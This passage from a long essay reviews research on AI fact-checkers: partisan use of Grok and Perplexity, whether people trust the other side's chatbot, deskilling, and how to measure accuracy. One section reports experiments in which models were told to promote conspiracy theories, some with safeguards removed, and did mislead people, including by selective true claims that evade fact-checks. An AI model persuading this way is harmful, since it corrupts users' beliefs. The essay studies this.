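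Requiring an AI to state when its conclusion would fail is the best answer to Levy, because it can give Tom something he can check without first deciding whom to trust. Suppose Alder's condition were that 5% is too low if the river passes the four-metre mark on the bridge in any of the next three winters. Tom and Leila could both read the mark. But this works only if a layperson can check at least one of the conditions early enough for it to be useful. Leila has to decide about the house this month, so she can't wait three winters.

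## Whether different people get different answers from AI

Tom and Leila got opposite flood estimates because they relied on different AIs that disagreed. A whole country could divide along political lines in the same way if people on each side used different AIs, those AIs gave different answers about the same claims, and people dismissed what the other side's AI told them. A single AI could also cause this division if it answered users differently depending on their politics. Those who expect people to choose AIs by political allegiance think most of this will happen. Those who expect convergence think the AIs will largely agree, so it will matter little who uses which.

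### Which AIs people consult

Much of the evidence comes from X, where people question AIs in public. A user who doubts a post can tag Grok, or the account of the AI search company Perplexity, and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected such requests made in English between February and September 2025. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most of it concerned politics, economics and current events. The latest version, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that it counts 1,555,275 requests.

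People who asked Grok leaned Republican, and people who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. In a thread about an earlier version, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity, and saw a first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees". These rates still imply substantial overlap. If X had equal numbers of users from each party, about 39% of the partisans asking Grok would be Democrats, and about 46% of those asking Perplexity would be Republicans.

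Asking a bot about a post is also not the same as relying on it. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 requests to Grok, in many languages, from the spring of 2025. Only 17.8% were requests to verify something, and 76.8% of the users appeared just once, though some of them may have asked more often because the study used a random sample of Grok's replies. Beyond X, the think tank ISD reports in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), its study of the US elections, that roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots every day, but that few voters knowingly use them for political information. ISD expects that share to grow.

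People's choice of AI follows their politics more closely when they can see how the AIs differ politically. In the experiment with left- and right-leaning chatbots described earlier, most liberals and most conservatives picked the one that matched their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, by He, Horne and Nevo, adds that 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning one. Participants saw a short list of the news outlets each chatbot would search, such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. They may have been choosing between news outlets rather than chatbots, and people seldom see such a list when they pick an AI in ordinary life. Even with the lists, over a third of the conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot.

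### How often the AIs disagree

Grok and Perplexity often rated the same post. In an earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that the bots agreed on 52.6% of these posts. On 13.6%, one bot rated a claim true and the other rated it false, and on the remaining third they differed less sharply.

For comparison, two bots that rated posts at random, each calling 40% true, 40% false and 20% something in between, would agree on 36% of the posts and contradict each other on 32%. Grok and Perplexity did much better, but someone who consulted only one of them would still have received the opposite verdict from the other on about one post in seven. Where both gave a definite verdict, they contradicted each other at least a fifth of the time. Wack and Warren found something similar in a later check, where a Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of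 its "false" ones.

Human fact-checkers disagree about as often. In the latest version, three hired professionals rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. The gap was larger in the earlier version, which had 100 posts. There, Grok's bot matched a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. If a Democrat and a Republican had each hired a professional to check these posts, they too would often have received different verdicts. Much of the disagreement between the bots may therefore come from posts that are hard to classify, such as those that put a true statistic in a misleading context.

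Some of the 13.6% may also come from bots answering inconsistently from one request to the next. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found Grok's fact-checks inconsistent. Two people with the same politics could get different answers from the same bot on the same afternoon. Researchers would need to know how often each bot gives contradictory answers to work out how much of the 13.6% reflects a real difference between Grok and Perplexity.

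On X in 2025, both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so Grok was often unfavourable to the people who used it most. This doesn't fit the view that people will sort themselves by allegiance, which also implies that each side's AI will tend to favour that side. Unfavourable ratings could make these users lose trust in Grok, just as Greg's trust in the AI collapsed after five answers in Nora's favour, although he reasoned correctly. But Republicans also asked for checks on Republican posts more often than on Democratic ones, and many presumably wanted to know whether the posts were accurate.

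Other comparisons from outside X also found that the AIs were similar. PsyPost describes a study in which Grok rejected creationism and affirmed that people are changing the climate, giving much the same reasons as rival systems. One of the researchers said they hadn't expected Grok to be so definite, given Musk's messaging. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. This similarity supports the prediction of convergence, but it also gives Republicans a reason to distrust all the AIs.

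More recent models may have moved apart. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. It told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, and their picks matched in less than 10% of the races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Local conditions made only a modest difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

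OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps did decline to answer. But Parikh later used simple prompts to get recommendations from them that largely matched the earlier ones, according to the Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). The report also cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for information about the elections.

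Whom to vote for is largely a question of values, so two people could get opposite recommendations and still share every standard of evidence. How the models reached their picks is more relevant to factual questions. Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and posts on X for 41%. The French site Begeek reports in *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. That suggests its picks depended heavily on what its searches returned. An AI that searches partisan sources for voting advice might search them for crime figures too, and then the models' answers would also differ on facts. Nobody has yet compared these models in the same way on several hundred factual claims.

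### Whether people listen to the other side's AI

He, Horne and Nevo tested this with 705 Americans in two experiments. They built both chatbots from the same model, GPT 5.1, told one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones, and restricted each to news sites that matched. Participants first rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. Then they questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used one chatbot for four headlines and the other for the remaining four, while in the second they used the chatbot they had chosen for all eight. The average changes in trust were:

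| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Both chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | Right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference to how much its verdicts changed people's trust in headlines. People lowered their trust in a false headline about as much whether they saw the chatbot as an ally or an opponent. The exception was true headlines that suited the other side. After a correct verdict, trust in these rose less when the chatbot also seemed politically distant, and more when it seemed moderate. Choosing a chatbot may also have opened a small gap between conservatives and liberals. The two groups started out with similar trust in true headlines from reputable outlets, but after using their chosen chatbots and getting correct verdicts, conservatives trusted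 these headlines somewhat less than liberals did.

Willingness to believe any AI brings people together only if the AIs agree. The right-hand columns of the table show how it could also drive them apart. If two people trust a true headline equally, and one gets a right verdict and the other a wrong one, they end up almost two points apart on a five-point scale. The left-leaning chatbot identified about 90% of true headlines correctly and the right-leaning one about 83%. One user would therefore have got the right verdict and the other a wrong or inconclusive one on between 7% and 27% of true headlines, depending on how much the chatbots' errors overlapped.

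These chatbots agreed more than truly partisan ones might. He, Horne and Nevo told both to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. All of the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from such sites, so the chatbots could often look up much the same answers, though they differed in tone and in their other sources. The experiments show that people will accept a correct verdict from an unfriendly source. But nobody had to choose between two chatbots that contradicted each other about the same headline, which would expose a difference in standards.

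Participants in these experiments knew which outlets the chatbots used but saw no familiar brand. Renault and colleagues tested the effect of brands in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity moved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they learned that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they learned that it came from Perplexity. Participants may have been reacting to Grok's famous owner and political reputation rather than to its verdicts.

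An AI can gain this kind of reputation easily. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

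Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning and by 0.86 points with it, a 28% smaller drop. Without the warning, 34.4% of participants abandoned the belief altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who were warned. The warning had similar effects on both parties. It is a mild version of evidential preemption, the technique that Begby named. People who had read it stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. Most of the persuasive effect survived, although years of hearing the same warning from trusted politicians might weaken it more than a single screen did. The warned participants were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which could leave fewer chances to persuade them.

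AI may persuade people who distrust it because they respond to the evidence rather than the source. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argues against conspiracy theories, and found that participants with little trust in AI still changed their beliefs substantially. It also cites an earlier experiment in which the conversations worked about equally well when people believed they were talking to a human expert. These participants may have been at least partly evaluating the reasons directly, which people can do equally well whatever they think of AI. This works less well when a bot on X gives a short verdict, because people have fewer reasons to weigh and the bot's name counts for more.

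Researchers disagree about whether conservatives take AI fact-checks less seriously than progressives do. CU Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. Hegemann's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) reports that AI was more effective than traditional methods at making Republicans less likely to share false posts by other Republicans. Both results could be right, since the first project measured belief and the second measured sharing. Conservatives did not respond worse to an AI than to a human fact-checker in either project.

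### Whether one AI answers different users differently

Even if nearly everyone used the same assistant, people could get different answers from it. The clearest evidence comes from Timoneda's scripted conversations and the tests with user profiles, in which some models changed their answers a good deal to suit the user and others hardly at all. Both measured what the models wrote for invented users, whereas studies of real people have mostly measured how people feel about an AI that knows them.

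*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is one of the longer studies. In it, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model received a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life and personality, a second group's received a running summary of earlier conversations, and a third group's received no information about them. People's views of how competent and useful the AI was, and how close they felt to it, changed mostly with repeated use, whichever model they had. Personalisation did affect how much people disclosed about themselves and how they responded to advice.

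Relationship advice seldom has a correct answer, so the study can't show whether personalised models give people different facts. It is still relevant to how people come to rely on an AI. If repetition alone changes how competent an AI seems, a person could grow attached to whichever one they started with, as Tom did with Alder, even without flattery. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring arguments to a person's background or starting opinion had only a small effect compared with changing the model or how it argued. Giving users different arguments for the same conclusion may therefore matter less than giving them different conclusions.

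A survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, suggests that talking to AI makes people more certain of what they already think. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that people were nearly three times as likely to come to doubt their beliefs through social media as through AI, and that 77% wanted AI to offer more alternative views and corrections. The Project attributes the increased certainty to a "sycophancy loop".

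Sycophancy is only one possible cause of rising certainty. Someone who suspects a rumour is false should become more certain after an AI gives them good evidence against it. People also choose what to ask, and they may ask AI about well-founded beliefs more often than they see those beliefs challenged on social media. Rising certainty divides people only if it rises on both sides of the same factual question, and a survey of how people feel after using AI can't establish that. The 77% figure also reflects what people said they wanted, whereas in the ratings of real answers discussed earlier, users often preferred the more agreeable answer.

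Developers can build an AI to challenge users' views. Tech and Social Cohesion describes two experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel, in which 1,035 Americans discussed one of their firmest political positions with a chatbot that argued against it. A version that acknowledged the person's view, paraphrased it and asked questions made people's positions less extreme and improved their feelings towards opponents. Sarah Cen, one of the MIT researchers who studied 16 million chatbot responses about an election, told Fortune (2025) that it might be better for models to begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the conversation develop from there. Two users would then at least start from the same answer.

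Everyone in a thread on X can read Grok's replies, so if it gave a Republican one answer and a Democrat another, somebody could post both side by side. If a private assistant with a memory did the same, neither user would know.

### What would settle it

None of these studies observed real people from both parties asking their usual AIs about the same factual claims. Burn-Murdoch's analysis came closest in design, since it matched users to chatbots by party, but language models simulated the users. A better test would recruit perhaps a thousand Democrats and a thousand Republicans and have them ask about the same fifty claims in their own words, from their own accounts, with any saved memory left on. At least half of the claims should be checkable against a record that people from both parties accepted beforehand. Each person would ask again a few days later, and once more from a new account.

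The researchers would then compare how often an AI gives contradictory answers when the same person asks twice, when two members of the same party ask, and when members of opposite parties ask. If the figures were 8%, 12% and 13%, people would be getting different answers fairly often, but politics would account for only about one percentage point, which would support the prediction of convergence. A last figure of 30% would support the prediction of sorting instead. If the gap between the parties disappeared when people used the fresh accounts, which have no stored profiles, personalisation would be responsible. If it remained, the likelier causes would be the choice of AI or the wording of the questions. Researchers would have to repeat the test with each major release, since Grok's political answers have already changed from one version to the next.

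A gap of that size would still show only that people had different beliefs and sources. To find out whether they also had different standards, the researchers would have to show each person the contradictory answer and the record that person had agreed to accept. People who then changed their minds would still share a standard with the other side, even if their AIs had given very different answers, but people who rejected the record because it contradicted their own AI's answer would no longer share that standard.

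## Whether AI leaves people better or worse at judging claims

Two people who agree to settle a dispute by checking a record must still be able to read it. Daniel may believe the truth about the heart drug because an AI told him what the trial found. That doesn't make him better at judging the next trial, and if he has stopped reading trials he may be getting worse at it. Using AI can therefore have opposite effects on the accuracy of a person's beliefs about the claims they discuss with it and on their discernment, meaning their ability to tell true claims from false ones without help.

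### What a conversation does to a belief

In 2024, Thomas Costello and others reported that people's belief in a conspiracy theory dropped substantially, and stayed lower, after a chatbot answered their particular reasons with facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether the same method could spread false beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for the theory or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. On average, belief changed as follows:

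| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The researchers allowed the models to lie in every row of the table except the third, and in those rows the truth had no consistent advantage. The largest changes did favor the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants thought the model promoting the theory had better arguments and told them more that was new, and it increased their trust in AI more. GPT-5.2, which the table leaves out, mostly ignored the instruction to promote a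 theory and argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced how much it misled people by nearly two-thirds. In about 15% of these conversations, it didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's, mostly because it used true statements selectively. An instruction to be accurate therefore removes most of the lies but leaves misleading selections of facts, which would pass a fact-check of each individual claim.

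Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Outside an experiment, though, nobody tells people after a conversation that the AI was lying, and people who trust the first AI may not listen to a second.

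These results suggest that people who talk to an AI do weigh its reasons, but have to take the facts in those reasons on trust because they can't check them during the conversation. This makes them vulnerable in much the same way as the people who followed wrong verdicts from partisan chatbots. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between participants' politics and how far the AI moved them, so the vulnerability was not confined to one political side.

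People seemed to apply a stricter standard to what they would say in public than to what they believed privately. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory reduced the share willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points. Yet private beliefs moved about as far in both directions when the model followed its instructions. A false belief that people are reluctant to repeat will spread more slowly, but it can still affect how they vote or whether they take a medicine.

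*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study mentioned earlier, found that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. Its 76,977 participants in Britain talked to models that argued for positions on 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive, but the same instruction reduced the share of accurate claims made by one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an overall average of under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

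People were persuaded by the number of claims the models made, and the models made more mistakes when they produced more claims. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have been persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, its output contained more falsehoods but convinced no more people. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

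Most people who ask an AI about politics use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this case for the UK AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They had 1,147 people research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and the chatbot users finished slightly sooner. In a follow-up with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed made no detectable difference.

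The researchers conclude that chatbots and search did equally well, which goes a little beyond their data. On their scale, research with either tool had an effect of 0.26, and they had set 0.05 as the largest difference between the tools they would call negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with a range of uncertainty from −0.09 to 0.13, so one tool could be somewhat better than the other. The study is still good evidence that ordinary use of these chatbots didn't lead people to believe many political falsehoods.

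### Conversation and the urge to check

How an AI talks can affect whether people question it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Each of 477 participants asked a question of what they thought was a new health assistant and got a false answer, such as that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

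The researchers also varied what participants could do about their doubts. Some saw a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer before going on, some could click it if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. They may have been warier from the start, but this can't explain the drop in trust among those who had to click.

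Since every answer was false, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people equally suspicious of true answers would have looked just as good. The experiment shows that checking made people more sceptical, which is useful when an AI is wrong, but not that it made them better at telling true answers from false ones.

### Four weeks of help with spotting fakes

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested discernment itself. Their chatbot was a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It copied the method of the 2024 debunking experiment, which they credit with reducing belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The study had three sessions, two weeks apart, and each session had three steps:

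1. Participants judged alone whether each of four news items was real or fake. An item was a headline with an image, and two of the four were fakes made with AI.
2. They discussed the same four items with the chatbot and judged them again.
3. They judged new items alone.

The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items in the third step, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of this loss was on fakes. Over the four weeks, accuracy trended down by about 26 points on fake items and 3 points on real ones. Participants seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. If they had just become readier to call everything real, they should have improved on the real items, unless they were already getting nearly all of those right.

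It is much less clear that AI caused this loss or that the loss lasted. The first step of each session also measured what people could do alone, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. On that measure, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, and the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The clear loss appeared only right after people had used the chatbot, near the end of a session of about 40 minutes. Tiredness could explain some of it, and so could a habit of relying on the AI that wore off between sessions.

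The study also had no group that did the same task for four weeks without AI. Such a group might also have declined, out of boredom or because the later items happened to be harder. It might have declined more, in which case the chatbot would have helped. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need this comparison to find the cause. They recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67. There is no way to know how the other 38 would have done.

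Participants also had good reason to rely on this AI, because the researchers had removed the six items it got wrong in testing and kept the 49 it got right. Over the four weeks, participants voiced agreement with it more often. That is a sensible response to a source that keeps being right, though the researchers see it as a sign of growing dependence. A study in which the chatbot was wrong one time in five would show whether people can still notice when they should stop agreeing.

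In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a better test. Researchers would randomly assign people to check claims with AI, practise checking them without AI, or do something unrelated. Some time later, everyone would judge new claims without AI. If AI had harmed people's discernment, those who used it would do worse than those who did something unrelated. Researchers would also compare the AI users with the people who had practised, because a person can learn something from an AI and still learn less than they would have by doing the work themselves.

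### Lost and gained skill in other work

No one has yet published a test of fact-checking that meets all of these conditions, but researchers have run controlled experiments on other skills. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which some of about 1,000 high school students could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics. These students did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions avoided most of the loss.

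Even fifteen minutes of using AI can make people worse at solving problems without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and took it away without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI could help weak participants avoid exclusion. When they instead based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%.

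How people had used the AI mattered more than whether they had it. Those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz and those without it 67%. The gap was largest on finding errors in code, the skill needed to catch an AI's mistakes. But programmers who asked the AI for explanations, or asked only about concepts, did much better than those who had it do the work. In both experiments people chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions.

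Some experiments found gains. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Most used the AI to explain things, and the gains faded for the few who had it write for them.

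*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program and found a small average benefit that could easily be due to chance. The results varied widely, partly because some studies let students keep the AI during the test. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people kept some of the benefit of AI help when they answered follow-up questions without it, with no sign of harm. But the questions came right after the task and were about it, so people may have remembered the answers without gaining any skill.

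Larger and longer studies exist, though they have weaker controls. Trattner describes one that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that using AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam marks.

In medicine, the best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for precancerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In the three months before their centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients could explain some of the difference.

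Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% after it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after were practically the same. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later procedures, but the study included only six doctors.

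Timing may explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The fake news study fits this explanation, since its participants did worst without help just after using the chatbot and better when they came back two weeks later. People may become less watchful while an AI is available without losing the underlying ability. If so, constant access to AI could still keep them less watchful.

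Fact-checking with AI probably carries a higher risk than studying with it, because people who ask Grok whether a post is true usually just want an answer. In mathematics and programming, this kind of use was associated with the worst results. But the harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. They lose practice if they would have looked up the original source, but if they would have believed the post and scrolled on, they lose none and may learn something from the reply.

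### Truer beliefs that fewer people can check

If AI improves people's beliefs but weakens their discernment, a population can become better informed and less able to notice when the AI is wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each form a view on 100 claims, and an AI is right about 90 of them. Most people adopt the AI's answers, while the rest judge every claim for themselves. In one version, 200 people judge for themselves and are right 70% of the time. In another, 40 people do, and with less practice they are right 55% of the time. The share of correct views across the population is 86% in the first version and 88.6% in the second.

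| | 200 people check | 40 people check |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that are true, across everyone | 86% | 89% |
| People who disagree with the AI when it is wrong | 140 | 22 |
| People who disagree with the AI when it is right | 60 | 18 |

The second population holds slightly truer beliefs, because fewer people reject the AI's good answers in favor of their own worse ones. But it has almost lost the ability to find the AI's mistakes. In the first population, a wrong answer drew 140 objectors and a right one drew 60, so anyone could guess which answers were wrong from the number of objectors. In the second, the numbers are 22 and 18, which are hard to tell apart. This assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently and that they judge the claims the AI gets wrong as well as they judge the others. Those claims may be the hardest ones, and if the checkers are worse at them, the number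 of objectors is a weaker sign of error in both populations.

The ability to judge claims matters for shared standards because people who trust an AI and people who don't can settle a dispute by checking the evidence themselves. If Daniel's AI says that the heart drug works and his neighbour distrusts all AI, they can still look up the trial and compare the deaths in each group. If neither can make sense of a trial any more, they have only the AI's word, which the neighbour doesn't accept. They would have lost a shared standard even though neither of them had changed their mind about what should count as evidence.

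Not everyone has to keep the skill. Hardwig's chains of trust need only end with somebody who has examined the evidence, and most people have never read a trial. But the neighbour has to trust that person. If only AI enthusiasts can still read trials, he may regard them as part of what he distrusts. A handful of capable people among the doubters could then do more to preserve a shared standard than thousands more among the enthusiasts.

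It also matters which skill people lose. Participants in the fake news study got worse at spotting AI-made images, which may soon be impossible to do by eye. Finding the original record and comparing it with the claim will stay useful however good the fakes become, but none of these experiments measured whether months of asking an AI make people worse at that.

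## How to measure the reliability of an AI fact-checker

People who disagree about a claim may still be able to agree on how often an AI is right about claims of that kind. Researchers usually measure this in four steps:

1. They choose a set of claims.
2. They obtain a reference verdict on each claim, usually a human fact-checker's judgement.
3. They put the claims to the AI and record its verdicts.
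4. They score the AI by how well its verdicts match the reference verdicts.

### Choosing the claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims in the news. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), it asked 11 chatbots in January about ten false claims spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

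This is good evidence that chatbots were passing on current misinformation, but ten claims are too few to compare one chatbot with another. Suppose a chatbot would repeat 28% of all such claims. On ten of them, it has an 18% chance of repeating at most one and a 12% chance of repeating five or more, so luck could make two equally reliable chatbots look very different. Asking about the same ten claims in several wordings helps only a little, because a chatbot that repeats a claim in one wording will often repeat it in another.

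All ten claims were also false, so a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would have got a perfect score. In an experiment described in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines. But it labelled some true headlines false, and people then believed those headlines less. Its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

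DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, avoided both problems. They tested 15 models on 6,137 true and false claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The drawback of using PolitiFact's archive is contamination, meaning that the AI may have access to the answers, either because it learned a published fact-check in training or because it finds the page when it searches the web. One version of GPT-4o with web search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. That is fine for a user whose question PolitiFact has already answered, but a high score earned this way is weak evidence of how well the model would judge claims that nobody has checked yet.

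Researchers can block an AI from the site whose verdicts it is being tested against, as *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) did when it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PolitiFact claims. But other sites repeat PolitiFact's conclusions, and a model may have learned them in training. A better control is to ask before any fact-check exists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims both before and after it published its own articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times. An AI that is right only afterwards is probably relying on the published article, and one that is still wrong afterwards has failed to find or use it. Full Fact asked about items it had reason to write about, so its test shows that these failures happen but not how common they are among the questions people ordinarily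 ask.

Testing with new claims creates a different difficulty. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, says that AI can be very helpful with often repeated myths but has glaring limits during breaking news, when a model has no existing body of information to draw on. An AI that searches the web can look for reports, but there may be no reliable ones in the first hours.

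During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, an AI-generated video appeared to show a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv. DFRLab counted 312 replies from Grok to people who asked about it. At first, 31% of the replies confirmed that the airport was damaged. Then a Community Note appeared under the post. Users of X write these notes, and X shows one only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and its answers improved, though some still treated the footage as real. For this video, Grok's accuracy depended heavily on whether people had already checked the claim. A test that asked only once, a week later, would have missed this. Testers can ask about the same event after an hour, a day and a week, and report the three scores separately.

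### Obtaining reference verdicts

When Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate the same posts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. If fact-checkers disagree that often, an AI's agreement with one of them doesn't measure the AI's accuracy. The table gives a made-up example with five claims, each of which has one right verdict that the testers don't know.

| Claim | Right verdict | Fact-checker A | Fact-checker B | First AI | Second AI |
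|---|---|---|---|---|---|
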